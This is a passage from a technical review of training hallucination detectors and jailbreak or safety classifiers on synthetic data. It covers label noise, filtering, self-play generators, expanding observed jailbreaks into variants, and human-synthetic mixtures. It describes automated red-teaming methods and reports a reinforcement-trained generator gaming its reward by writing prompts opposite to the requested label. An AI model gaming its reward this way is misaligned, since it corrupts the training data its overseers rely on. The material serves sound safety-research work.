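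P(noisy label = 1 | x) = (1 − a − b)η(x) + b.

A classifier trained on the noisy labels learns this probability instead of η(x).

For example, suppose a training set contains 1,000 supported answers. The developers labelled 900 of them correctly. The other 100 are failed injections, which the generator should have spoiled but didn't, so their label is "hallucinated". Every real hallucination has the right label. Then a = 0 and b = 0.1, and the classifier learns 0.9η(x) + 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5 it flags every text for which

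0.9η(x) + 0.1 > 0.5, which means η(x) > 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

The classifier now flags texts that are probably acceptable. Errors in the other direction make it too lenient. The human check of the rewrites by Zhang's team implies *a* ≈ 0.34 and *b* ≈ 0.09, so a detector that learned those labels perfectly would flag a text only when η(x) exceeded about 0.72.

Under the formula, such errors are easy to correct. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that the noisy probability is a linear function of the true one, so the texts stay in the same order as long as a + b is less than 1. The developers only have to move the cut-off, to 0.55 in the first example. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) also concludes that a model trained on noisy labels makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels, once it has the right cut-off. However, the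 model needs more training examples when the labels are noisy.

However, the formula assumes that label errors within each class are independent of the text, and generator errors are not. A generator refuses the worst requests more often than the mild ones, and drifts more in long role plays than in short paraphrases. Suppose that in the mystery-game data, 60% of the harmless role plays are labelled "positive" because of drift, while the plain questions are all labelled correctly. For role plays, a = 0 and b = 0.6, so a completely harmless one gets a score of 0.6. A plain question that is slightly more likely than not to be a violation, with η = 0.55, gets 0.55. The harmless role play ranks above the suspicious question, and no threshold can correct that order, so the developers have to find and remove the mislabelled role plays.

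Chen and colleagues compared random labeling errors with errors on texts that people find difficult. They trained a detector with seven billion parameters on human labels, then on versions in which 15% of the labels were wrong. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In two others, they used the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, so the errors fell on the difficult texts.

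| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| 15% from one or more dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| 15% from dissenting labels picked at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |

The paper's introduction says that errors tied to the text do more damage, but its results section reports no significant difference. Both statements have some support, since the three noisy versions have nearly the same F1, but random flips left accuracy intact while the dissenting labels lowered it by three to four points. The loss is modest for a training set with 15% of its labels wrong. Annotators' mistakes on difficult texts are also less severe than those of a generator that fails on a whole style of prompt.

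### Attacks that missed their target

Anthropic ran into that more serious kind of error when it added automated red-teaming to its training data. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write attacks on a chatbot, some of them several turns long. The model outlined each conversation before filling in the stages. Other models read the chatbot's answers and counted an attack as successful if the answer was not a refusal and met a definition of harmful information.

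When the team trained on every attack that met this standard, the classifiers flagged too many harmless prompts. Often, the chatbot had written about a related subject without answering the original question, and the graders had still counted the attack as successful. In the mystery game, the equivalent would be labeling the retired detective's general advice as a spoiler. Including these loosely related attacks also lowered the classifiers' performance on the team's automated tests, so it did more than make them stricter.

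The team now used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the answer each attack produced with the answer a model without safety training gave to the original question, and kept the attack only if the two answers overlapped enough. The team could now also add a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When the team used them, the attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

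The overlap check is stronger than GPT-4o's check in HAD because it compares each text with a reference answer instead of relying on a model's judgment of what is harmful. The harmless questions dilute the wrong labels without removing them. If the training data has 100 acceptable texts on a subject and all of them are mislabelled, b for that subject is 1. Adding another 100 with correct labels lowers b to 0.5.

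This is the clearest published account of unfiltered synthetic data damaging a jailbreak classifier, but Sharma and colleagues give no figures for the damage or for how much each remedy helped.

### Checking with other models

In *FaithLens*, a paper on hallucination detection, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the public data behind FactCG, which includes claims and documents generated by the MiniCheck method. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, reason about each example, explain its verdict and give a label. If its label differed from the one in the dataset, they discarded the example.

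They then applied two more filters. One kept an explanation only if it made the model in training more confident of the correct label. The other was meant to preserve variety, because an agreement check tends to keep easy examples and throw out hard ones. They showed the model each candidate as a worked example before a set of representative test cases, and kept the candidate if it made the correct label more likely in at least half of them. Together the filters cut the training data from 52,000 to 28,000 examples.

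| Training data | Average macro-F1 on 12 tests | Standard deviation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters | 0.864 | 0.046 |
| Without the label check | 0.835 | 0.053 |
| Without the explanation check | 0.858 | 0.048 |
| Without the variety check | 0.850 | 0.064 |
| No filters | 0.812 | 0.067 |

The label check added 2.9 points, more than either of the others. Part of that gain is specific to detectors that explain their verdicts. When DeepSeek disagreed with the dataset, its reasoning supported one verdict while the training label gave the other, so keeping these examples would train the detector to contradict its own explanations. A detector that only outputs a score would not have this problem and might gain less from the check.

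Si and colleagues also reported the cost of running each model on 1,200 test examples. Scaling up those costs gives a rough price for filtering a dataset of 100,000 examples. The macro-F1 scores come from the same 12 tests.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost of 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens 8B | 0.864 | $8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.844 | $100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.761 | $610 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | $950 |
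| GPT-5.2 | 0.861 | $1,275 |
| o1 | 0.768 | $11,700 |

Price was a poor guide to accuracy. These figures are from late 2025 and newer models will have changed the ranking, but checking every label with a second model is affordable.

Several models can also vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If they all make mistakes on the same texts, the majority is still right in only 80%. The two language models and two detectors that voted in the pipeline by Liu and colleagues were different enough for some of their mistakes to cancel out. But their average macro-F1 scores ranged widely in the team's own tests, from 0.685 to 0.817, and the team combined the verdicts according to each judge's confidence, which can differ from its accuracy. The best of the four, Qwen3-32B, had also written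 the answers and injected the errors, so it was judging its own output.

Another way to look for unreliable labels is to change the labelling model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a detector reached an AUC of 0.910 on 224 answers labelled by Claude Sonnet 4, and slightly more when the stronger Claude Opus 4 labelled them. The result evidently did not depend on errors particular to one model. However, both models come from Anthropic, so they may share mistakes that this comparison cannot reveal.

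For some tasks, labels can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a detector on solutions to mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final result with the known one. If the result is wrong but the annotating models found no error in the working, they must have missed one, so the pipeline discards the example. It also discards examples with inconsistent annotations, meaning those in which no part of the text has a combined hallucination score of at least 0.5. About 49,000 examples remained.

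Filtering doesn't always help. Developers who train models to write code often keep a generated program only if it passes tests that a model also wrote. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites a comparison in which this brought no improvement over unfiltered data, and argues that the checker's ability limits the quality of the filtered data. HAD's tiny gain fits that argument, since its checker had no more knowledge than the generator.

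### Human checks

People are not automatically better than models on a single reading. The 18 annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues were fluent in English and went through two rounds of training, yet each was right only about 77% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% of the model that judged the same kind of material. Long source documents probably explain much of this. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Had their mistakes been independent, and the choice simply yes or no, the figure would have been

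0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 92%,

so human errors overlap a little as well.

In the first round, two people labelled each example. If they disagreed, the team added two more annotators, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, the team removed the weakest annotators and had three people label every example. It identified the weakest annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of disagreements, without needing the correct answers.

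Labelling a whole synthetic dataset this way would defeat its purpose. At the 20 cents per label that Zhang's team paid for short dialogue replies, one reading of 100,000 examples would cost $20,000, or 200 times as much as DeepSeek. Most teams check a small sample instead. A sample of n examples with an error rate p gives a margin of roughly

±2√(p(1 − p) / n).

Of the 100 examples checked for TrueTeacher, 11 were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. In each half of the MiniCheck data, about eight of 40 examples were wrong, which gives a range of about 7% to 33%. With the 1,240 examples behind HADTest, the margin of error is under three percentage points.

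This kind of spot check removes almost none of the bad examples, because reviewers read only a sample. But it lets developers estimate a and b, which is enough to correct the threshold if the errors are random. To find out whether they are, developers have to break the sample down by error type, language or style of disguise, with enough examples in each group to measure. IBM's annotators labelled about 2,000 of Granite Guardian's synthetic pairs, which would be enough for 20 groups of 100.

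## Generators that adapt to the classifier

Examples from a generator that never changes become less useful as the classifier trains on them. With the usual binary cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the classifier's logit has size |p − y|, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. For a generated hallucination, the gradient is 0.50 if the detector gives it a 0.50 probability of being a hallucination, but only 0.01 if the detector gives it 0.99. Once the detector reliably catches the generator's usual mistakes, most new examples have almost no effect. This may be why a second round of data from SingGuard's generators added so little.

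If the generator was meant to write a hallucination but wrote something true, the example is mislabelled. A good detector gives the text a low hallucination score, which conflicts with the label, so the example's pull on the detector during training stays close to 1. More data from the same generator can therefore make a detector worse, because wrong labels account for a growing share of what it learns.

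Some teams instead revise the generator as the classifier improves, or generate new data from attacks the classifier missed. The hard part is choosing the generator's objective.

### Rewarding the classifier's mistakes

The simplest feedback loop rewards the generator for text that the classifier gets wrong. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple tried this in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), using a small classifier of harmful prompts and a seven-billion-parameter generator. They asked the generator for a safe or an unsafe prompt and set its reward to the classifier's loss on that prompt.

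The loss depends on the label that the team requested, so the generator can get a higher reward by writing a prompt that doesn't match that label. Suppose it is asked for an unsafe prompt. A cleverly disguised one might get a score of 0.3 from the classifier, for a loss of −log 0.3 ≈ 1.2. A harmless one might get 0.02, for a loss of 3.9, which is more than three times the reward.

The generator learned to do exactly that, writing unsafe prompts when the team asked for safe ones and the reverse. The team discovered this by reading the data after the expected gains failed to appear. On ToxicChat, the classifier got worse:

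| Training data | F1 | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With 10,000 examples from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With one round of rewards for the generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With two rounds of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on hard examples lowered the classifier's F1 but improved its ranking of prompts, so a better threshold might have recovered the lost F1. After two rounds of rewards, the ranking was also worse than at the start, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

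The generator can also produce text that no user would write. Apple's generator collapsed into long strings of "and" and "the", or into repetitive code comments, when it was trained with reinforcement learning methods that put few limits on how far it could change. The team switched to a method that penalizes moving too far from the original model. The penalty discourages gibberish but does not prevent wrong labels, because a fluent harmless prompt can be close to what the original model would write.

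A generator can also fool a hallucination detector by writing a true statement, which makes it hard to measure how difficult its errors are to detect. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), one model inserts errors into image captions and revises them against a detector. After one round, F1 fell to 0.48 for GPT-5.2 and 0.42 for a smaller model, and by the third round it was 0.43 and 0.39. The scores may have fallen because the errors became harder to spot or because more of them were no longer errors. *MedHallu* (2025), which rewrites invented medical answers until they fool another model, therefore also checks their quality and correctness.

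### Training the generator and detector in turn

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, designed their rewards with this loophole in mind. The generator and the detector start as copies of the same open model. The detector first learns from RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported passages in chatbots' answers. The generator starts with only a prompt, which gives it a question and some passages from HotpotQA and asks for a plausible but incorrect answer. Each round of training then has two stages:

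1. The team freezes the detector and trains the generator by reinforcement learning. The detector judges each answer ten times, with some randomness, and c is the share of tries in which it calls the answer hallucinated.
2. The team freezes the generator and trains the detector on the generator's most useful answers and a similar number of faithful ones. The detector earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

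The generator's basic reward for an answer is 1 − c, where c is the fraction of the time that the detector catches it. An answer that the detector catches three times in ten earns 0.7. An answer that it never catches earns 0 instead of 1, because the answer may be true and because the detector cannot learn from an example it always gets wrong. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional correct verdict to reinforce.

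This rule alone doesn't close the loophole. Suppose the question is when the Marion saved 41 people, and the generator truthfully answers "1911". If the detector wrongly flags the answer once in ten tries, it earns 0.9, the highest possible reward. The team therefore added two tests, and an answer has to pass at least one of them to earn anything. Either the correct answer must be missing, or the text must name a person, place or thing that appears in neither the question nor the passages. "In 1962" passes the first test, and "in 1911, under Captain Hale" passes the second. A third answer, "during a storm", avoids the question, and the team penalises evasions and refusals:

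reward = −1 if the answer is evasive, and otherwise g · (1 − c) if c > 0, or 0 if c = 0,

where g is 1 if the answer passes either test and 0 if it fails both. These tests look for signs of an error and don't read the answer for meaning. A true answer that spells the museum's name in an unfamiliar way could still pass.

The team takes the faithful answers from the original model and removes those that disagree with the known answer. The dataset's own correct answers are only a few words long, so using them would let the detector judge by length.

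The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the tasks in each benchmark. "With reasoning" means the detector writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

| Detector and benchmark | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no reasoning, RAGTruth | 0.789 | 0.805 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning, RAGTruth | 0.773 | 0.784 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with reasoning, RAGTruth | 0.674 | 0.729 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
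| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning, LLM-AggreFact | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.844 | – |
| The same, with a frozen generator | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.736 | – |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the third row, in which a small model nearly matches GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt (0.745). Reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels brought the same fine-tuned model only to 0.701, so the generated answers were more useful than further training on the human-labelled ones. However, the version without reasoning scored 0.789 before any self-play. A developer who only needs a verdict would do better to start with that version, to which one round of self-play adds one to two points.

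The last two rows compare an adaptive generator with a fixed one. In the first round, the detectors trained with them differ by half a point. In the second, the detector trained with the fixed generator falls by almost ten points, while the one trained with the adaptive generator improves. The paper attributes the later gains to the generator's training. It doesn't explain the drop, though the growing influence of mislabelled examples could be the cause. In practice, a developer would notice the drop and keep the first-round detector, which scored 0.833. The detector trained with the adaptive generator scored 0.844, so the practical advantage of adapting the generator is about one point.

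The team also tested the safeguards by removing them, generating answers to 500 new questions and reading ten answers from each version.

| Version of the reward | Answers kept for training | Hallucinations among ten checked |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 91 | 9 |
| No penalty for evasion | 277 | 7 |
| No tests for an error | 500 | 0 |
| Neither safeguard | 500 | 0 |

Even with only ten answers, a count of zero is strong evidence that the generator had switched to writing faithful text. The difference between nine and seven is too small to show that the penalty for evasion improves the labels. The team didn't train detectors on the unprotected data, so it is unknown how much that data would lower accuracy.

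The third and fourth versions had an average reward of 1.000, which the published formula can't produce with ten tries. Those runs probably used a different formula, perhaps one that didn't give zero to answers the detector never catches. If so, they removed two safeguards at once.

The safeguards discard most of what the generator writes, and the remaining examples are only moderately difficult for the detector. The 91 answers kept under the full reward had an average reward of 0.288, which means the detector still caught them in about 71% of tries.

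### Making generated queries look real

In Fence, Lakara and colleagues use feedback to make the generated queries more realistic. The feedback comes from a second language model, the discriminator, and the classifier to be trained takes no part. The discriminator is given one real query and one generated query, and it outputs which is which and why. A summary of these explanations lists the features that gave generated queries away and the features that misled the discriminator. A third component, the optimizer, rewrites the generator's instructions to produce fewer of the first and more of the second. The process repeats for a set number of rounds, or stops earlier if the optimizer predicts no further improvement. Only the instructions change, so the method works with models that a developer can't retrain.

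In this data, every real query is harmless and every generated query is meant to break a rule. The discriminator could therefore tell them apart by looking for the violation. The generator's surest way to fool it would be to write harmless queries, which would then be mislabeled.

The team ran into this problem when it also let the optimizer revise the discriminator's instructions. The original instructions were to judge only language, coherence and fluency. One revised version described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful, and added an instruction to look for harmful content. The team restored the original instructions and kept them fixed. This weakens the incentive to write harmless queries, but the published pipeline doesn't check whether a finished query breaks the rule.

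The paper also doesn't report how often the discriminator was right, although the procedure records it. A rate near 50% would have shown that the discriminator couldn't tell real queries from generated ones. The evidence for the method is instead the performance of the finished classifiers, which the team tested on real queries with human labels and scored by macro-F1. The team trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,000 queries for prompt injection and 500 for off-topic questions, half of them generated.

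| Task | GPT-5.2 with a prompt | Gemma, data from a single pass | Gemma, data from the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The single-pass data came from the same generator without feedback, so the last two columns show the gain over a fixed generator, which is 6 points for prompt injection and 21 for off-topic questions. The off-topic gain is less impressive in practice. The test had 46 off-topic queries and 154 acceptable ones. The published scores imply that the classifier caught about two of the off-topic queries after a single pass and about 22 after the full loop, when it also wrongly flagged about 24 acceptable ones. Its final accuracy of 76% was slightly below the 77% that a classifier would get by flagging nothing.

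The loop evidently improved the data, but not necessarily by making it more realistic. Repeated rewriting could also have made the instructions clearer or the violations more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Expanding a few observed attacks

Developers can also wait until an attack gets through and then generate variations on it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this approach on six families of jailbreak. The researchers gave a language model one successful attack from each family and tried 1,000 times to generate others in the same style with different harmful requests. They used the results to adapt five kinds of defence, including text-matching rules and a trained classifier. The best was Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on the variants and on harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.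 With this defence, new attacks from the same families succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and modified forms of those attacks 93.6% less often.

In this method the generator receives no reward, so it cannot learn to exploit one, and its examples stay close to an attack that worked. The label is still correct only if the generator follows its instructions.

The experiment also measured how much the generated variants helped. When the team replaced them with repeated copies of the observed attacks, keeping the training set the same size, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and modified forms. With the variants, the rate was about 1.3%. The choice of generator mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, but models of intermediate strength showed no steady trend.

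Peng and colleagues found that refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. However, the test queries also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that training on the same collection probably helped. The result is therefore weak evidence about over-refusal in other settings.

Since April 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor has used a more elaborate version of this approach in its commercial classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates, three for new jailbreak techniques and three for new categories of harmful content. Each round starts when Sangfor's staff confirm a gap and describe it in writing, with at least 30 examples. Software helps them find new categories by searching for groups of conversations that are far in meaning from anything in the training data.

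For a new technique, language models infer rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests whose labels Sangfor already knows. As in the work by Anthropic's team, these include both harmful and harmless requests. For a new category, the models imitate the examples and write harmless look-alikes on the same subject. In the gambling round, one harmful query is about which betting system is more scientific, and a harmless one is about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

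To keep the labels correct, the system turns the staff's description into two sets of checking instructions. One set is for finding legitimate discussion among the examples labelled harmful, and the other is for finding disguised violations among those labelled harmless. Examples that fail their check go back to the generator.

The system then selects training data by running the deployed classifier eight times on each example. An example counts as hard if any of the eight classifications is wrong or their average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps every hard example and adds easy ones with the same label, half as many for the label that the classifier handles better and a quarter as many for the other. The published totals for the gambling round imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The system would then have added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless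 ones, for a total of 2,740.

Each new version starts from the same base model and trains on all the data kept so far. The system releases it only if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the new version falls just short, the system tries to repair it with reinforcement learning.

| New threat, in order | F1 before its round | F1 after its round | F1 after all six rounds |
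|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.727 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| False claims about territory | 0.246 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 0.700 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Help with gambling | 0.600 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Role play | 0.873 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.687 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The classifier's scores on older threats barely fell, dropping by no more than a point from one version to the next. On six public benchmarks of general safety, the last version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the first. The score on one of these benchmarks fell by four points in the gambling round but recovered in the next.

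The improvements on the new threats are probably smaller in ordinary traffic. Sangfor built the test sets largely from conversations that its deployed classifier had got wrong, which lowers the "before" scores. Three sets of attacks based on other researchers' methods provide an independent check. Judging by the F1 scores, recall on those sets rose from 56–70% to 86–94%. The three sets contain no harmless text, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

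Selecting examples according to the classifier's mistakes had less effect than generating data for the threat in the first place:

| Training examples from the new round | F1, gambling | F1, role play |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Sangfor's selection | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Hard examples only | 0.901 | 0.894 |

The selection raised the score by a little over a point for gambling and not at all for role play, but it cut the new training data by about 32% and 44%, respectively. Training on the hard examples alone gave much worse results. Ming and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance, because hard examples tend to have whichever label the old classifier handled badly. Wrong labels may also contribute, since a mislabelled example counts as hard when the classifier judges it correctly.

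The three teams that score examples by difficulty treat the hardest ones differently. Yang's team gives no reward for hallucinations that the detector never catches. Apple's team drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss before fine-tuning its generator. Sangfor keeps every hard example and relies on its earlier label checks. Its ablations remove only the selection and the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't measure how much those checks help.

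Sangfor's process takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In its first two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The generating models wrote that language too poorly to produce useful examples, so staff took over after two failed attempts.

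## Combining synthetic examples with human labels

Even Sangfor's largely automated process starts from at least 30 examples that its staff have confirmed. Other developers have hundreds or thousands of human labels and must decide how to combine them with synthetic data. Models for fact verification, a task similar to hallucination detection, lost little accuracy when generated examples replaced up to 90% of the human ones, but much more when they replaced the rest. Developers also need real conversations for other tasks, such as setting the threshold.

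### Replacing human examples and adding to them

In a replacement experiment, researchers keep the total number of training examples fixed and vary the synthetic share. With 5,000 examples and a synthetic share of 90%, the classifier trains on 500 human examples and 4,500 synthetic ones. The result shows how useful synthetic examples are compared with human ones. In an addition experiment, researchers keep all the human examples and add synthetic ones, which shows whether the additions help a developer who already has those labels.

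Adding synthetic examples to human ones can improve a classifier even if each synthetic example is less useful than a human one. Suppose 1,000 human examples give a classifier an F1 of 0.80. Replacing half of them with synthetic examples might lower it to 0.77, while adding 500 synthetic examples to the full set might raise it to 0.82. Results from adding examples are harder to interpret than results from replacing them, though, because a gain could come from the content of the new examples, from having more data of any kind, or from a different balance of classes.

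*RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of models that mark up findings in radiology reports, tested synthetic data both as a replacement for human-labelled data and as an addition to it. Models trained only on synthetic reports usually came within one or two F1 points of models trained on the same number of human-labelled reports. Adding 30% synthetic data to the human data slightly lowered the score for three of the four types of finding.

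### Fact verification with 0% to 100% synthetic data

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human training examples with synthetic ones in four fact-verification datasets and four question-answering datasets. GPT-3.5 read a passage and three human-made examples, then wrote a claim with a label or a question with an answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different mixtures of human and synthetic data and always tested it on human data. They specified each claim's label in advance because GPT-3.5 otherwise made about 90% of its claims true.

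On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until the synthetic share reached 90%, then dropped sharply. The table shows the question-answering results in BLEU, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
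| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

A small number of human examples prevented most of the drop. In a set of 5,000, replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones raised the average ROPES score over three runs from 59.6 to 69.5.

In question answering, some of that gain may come from the form of the answers. Generated answers are longer than human ones, and BLEU penalises a correct answer of the wrong length. A looser measure, which checks only whether one answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2% on CoQA when the synthetic share went from 90% to 100%. The model trained only on synthetic data may often have given the right answer in different words.

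Length can't explain the drop in fact verification, where the model only gives a verdict. In another experiment that may help explain the drop, Ashok and May trained models on two fact-verification datasets and measured their accuracy on a third.

| Tested on | All human | 50% synthetic | 75% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0% | 65.9% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| FEVER | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 76.0% |
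| SciFact | 71.8% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 64.4% |

Human data was still better, but the decline was steady. The researchers suggest that a few human examples have an outsized effect only when they come from the same source as the test data. Such examples probably teach the model a dataset's conventions, such as how far a claim may go beyond the evidence and still count as supported. A developer who can afford only 125 labels should therefore use them on text from its own application.

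In both fact verification and grounding-error detection, a model reads a source and a claim and decides whether the source supports the claim. Ashok and May also grouped contradicted claims with claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, as a hallucination detector does. But the claims in these experiments are mostly single sentences that people wrote, while a detector reads long chatbot answers. Their "human data" usually means human text as well as human labels, whereas a detector needs human labels on machine-written text. WANLI comes closest to that, since GPT-3 wrote its examples and people then revised and labelled them.

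Other studies suggest that the value of human data depends on how much of it there is and how fine the distinctions the classifier has to make are. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), which covers text classification in many languages, found human and synthetic examples about equally useful up to 100 examples. After that, more human examples kept improving the classifier, while the gains from synthetic examples levelled off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% for widely used languages and up to 10% for the others.

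Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, carried out a replacement experiment on safety classifiers at IBM. They wanted classifiers of toxic or harmful text to recognise inputs outside their subject, and trained them on either real or synthetic examples of such outsiders. With mathematics problems and computer code, both kinds of training worked almost perfectly. The harder outsiders came from the same dataset as the harmful text but belonged to different categories of harm. On one such group, the classifier mistook 22% of the outsiders for its own subject after training on real examples and 56% after training on synthetic ones. (The researchers set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of the texts that did belong.)

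### How many synthetic examples match 200 human ones

Ashok and May also measured how much synthetic data it takes to match a small human addition. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

y = a₀ + a₁ log x,

where x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y*, and solved for the size of the purely synthetic set that would reach it:

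x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁).

Subtracting the original size from x* gives the number of synthetic examples that the 200 human ones are worth. The table's last column gives the cost of those synthetic examples at $0.008 each, which is what Zhang's team paid for generated dialogue replies. The same team paid $0.20 per human label, so 200 labels would cost $40.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed (median) | Cost |
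|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | $295 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | $135 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | $48 |
| FEVER | 237 | $2 |

At these prices, human labels are the better buy for three of the four datasets. This comparison is rough because Zhang's team paid people to label short, existing replies, and checking a long answer against a document costs more. On FEVER, 200 human examples helped little more than 200 synthetic ones. The researchers attribute this to saturation, since adding data of any kind soon stopped helping.

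The estimates are also very sensitive to small errors in the score, because the formula puts the score in an exponent. As an invented example, suppose the curve is y = 60 + 2 log x and the starting set has 5,000 synthetic examples. If adding 200 human examples brings the score to 80, x* is about 22,000, so the human examples are worth about 17,000 synthetic ones. If the measured score is 79 instead, they are worth only about 8,400. The table is good evidence that human examples can be worth many times their number in synthetic ones, but not of the exact ratio.

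### Mixtures in safety classifiers

*PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) varied the amount of synthetic data added to a fixed human set. The task was to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes, from harmless to extremist. The synthetic examples were paraphrases of messages from the four rarest classes. Macro-F1 on the test set was 0.597 with no synthetic data, 0.623 with a synthetic share of 5%, and between 0.465 and 0.585 with five other shares between 2% and 15%.

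Pulipaka concludes that synthetic data works best in a narrow range around a 5% share, but the evidence is weak. The test set has only three extremist messages, and missing one would have lowered the best score by about 0.032, more than the gain of 0.026. The version without synthetic examples did best on the validation data, which developers would normally use to choose the share.

Results are better when labels are scarce. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which guides a generator towards particular kinds of toxic text, reports that its synthetic examples can be as effective as real annotated ones in this setting.

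No published study appears to have varied the share of human labels in a jailbreak classifier's training data to isolate their contribution. The closest test is the WildGuard ablation that removed real users' prompts, but a moderation tool had labelled those prompts.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

An older system shows what labelled text from a developer's own product can add. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI used at the time to find hateful, sexual, violent and other unwanted content. OpenAI trained it on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled examples from its own traffic. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve on real traffic. On this measure, random guessing scores about the same as the share of positives.

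| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With labelled traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic data helped most with hateful content. Earlier versions of the classifier had flagged the phrase "black women" by itself. To correct this, the team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that neither the adjective nor the mention of a group was enough to make a sentence hateful.

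Labelled traffic helped much more, but it had two advantages, since people had labelled it and it came from the same source as the test. The team didn't train a version on public data and labelled traffic alone, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful once the labelled traffic was added.

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues generated two synthetic examples for every labelled one they had, and labelled each according to the prompt that produced it. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. But for rare categories, they sent generated texts to human annotators before using them, and saw a clear improvement. They suspect that unchecked synthetic labels help mainly when a developer has few or no other labels.

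Real text helped even without labels. The team trained a critic to distinguish public examples from OpenAI's traffic using the classifier's internal representation of the text, and trained the classifier to make the two hard to tell apart. This pushed the classifier towards features that both sources share. With public training data and 100,000 unlabelled texts from OpenAI's traffic, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, a much larger gain than the synthetic data brought. When the training data included labelled traffic, the method added only 0.011.

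### Choosing what people should label

Labelling random traffic is wasteful when positives are rare. In OpenAI's random samples, 0.03% of texts contained hateful threats, so a batch of 2,000 would be expected to contain less than one. The team instead used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the next batch. In its experiment, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and the team selected about 2,000 of them by three rules:

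- Some were random, to keep part of the training data representative.
- Some had high scores in a category, because they were likely to be positive.
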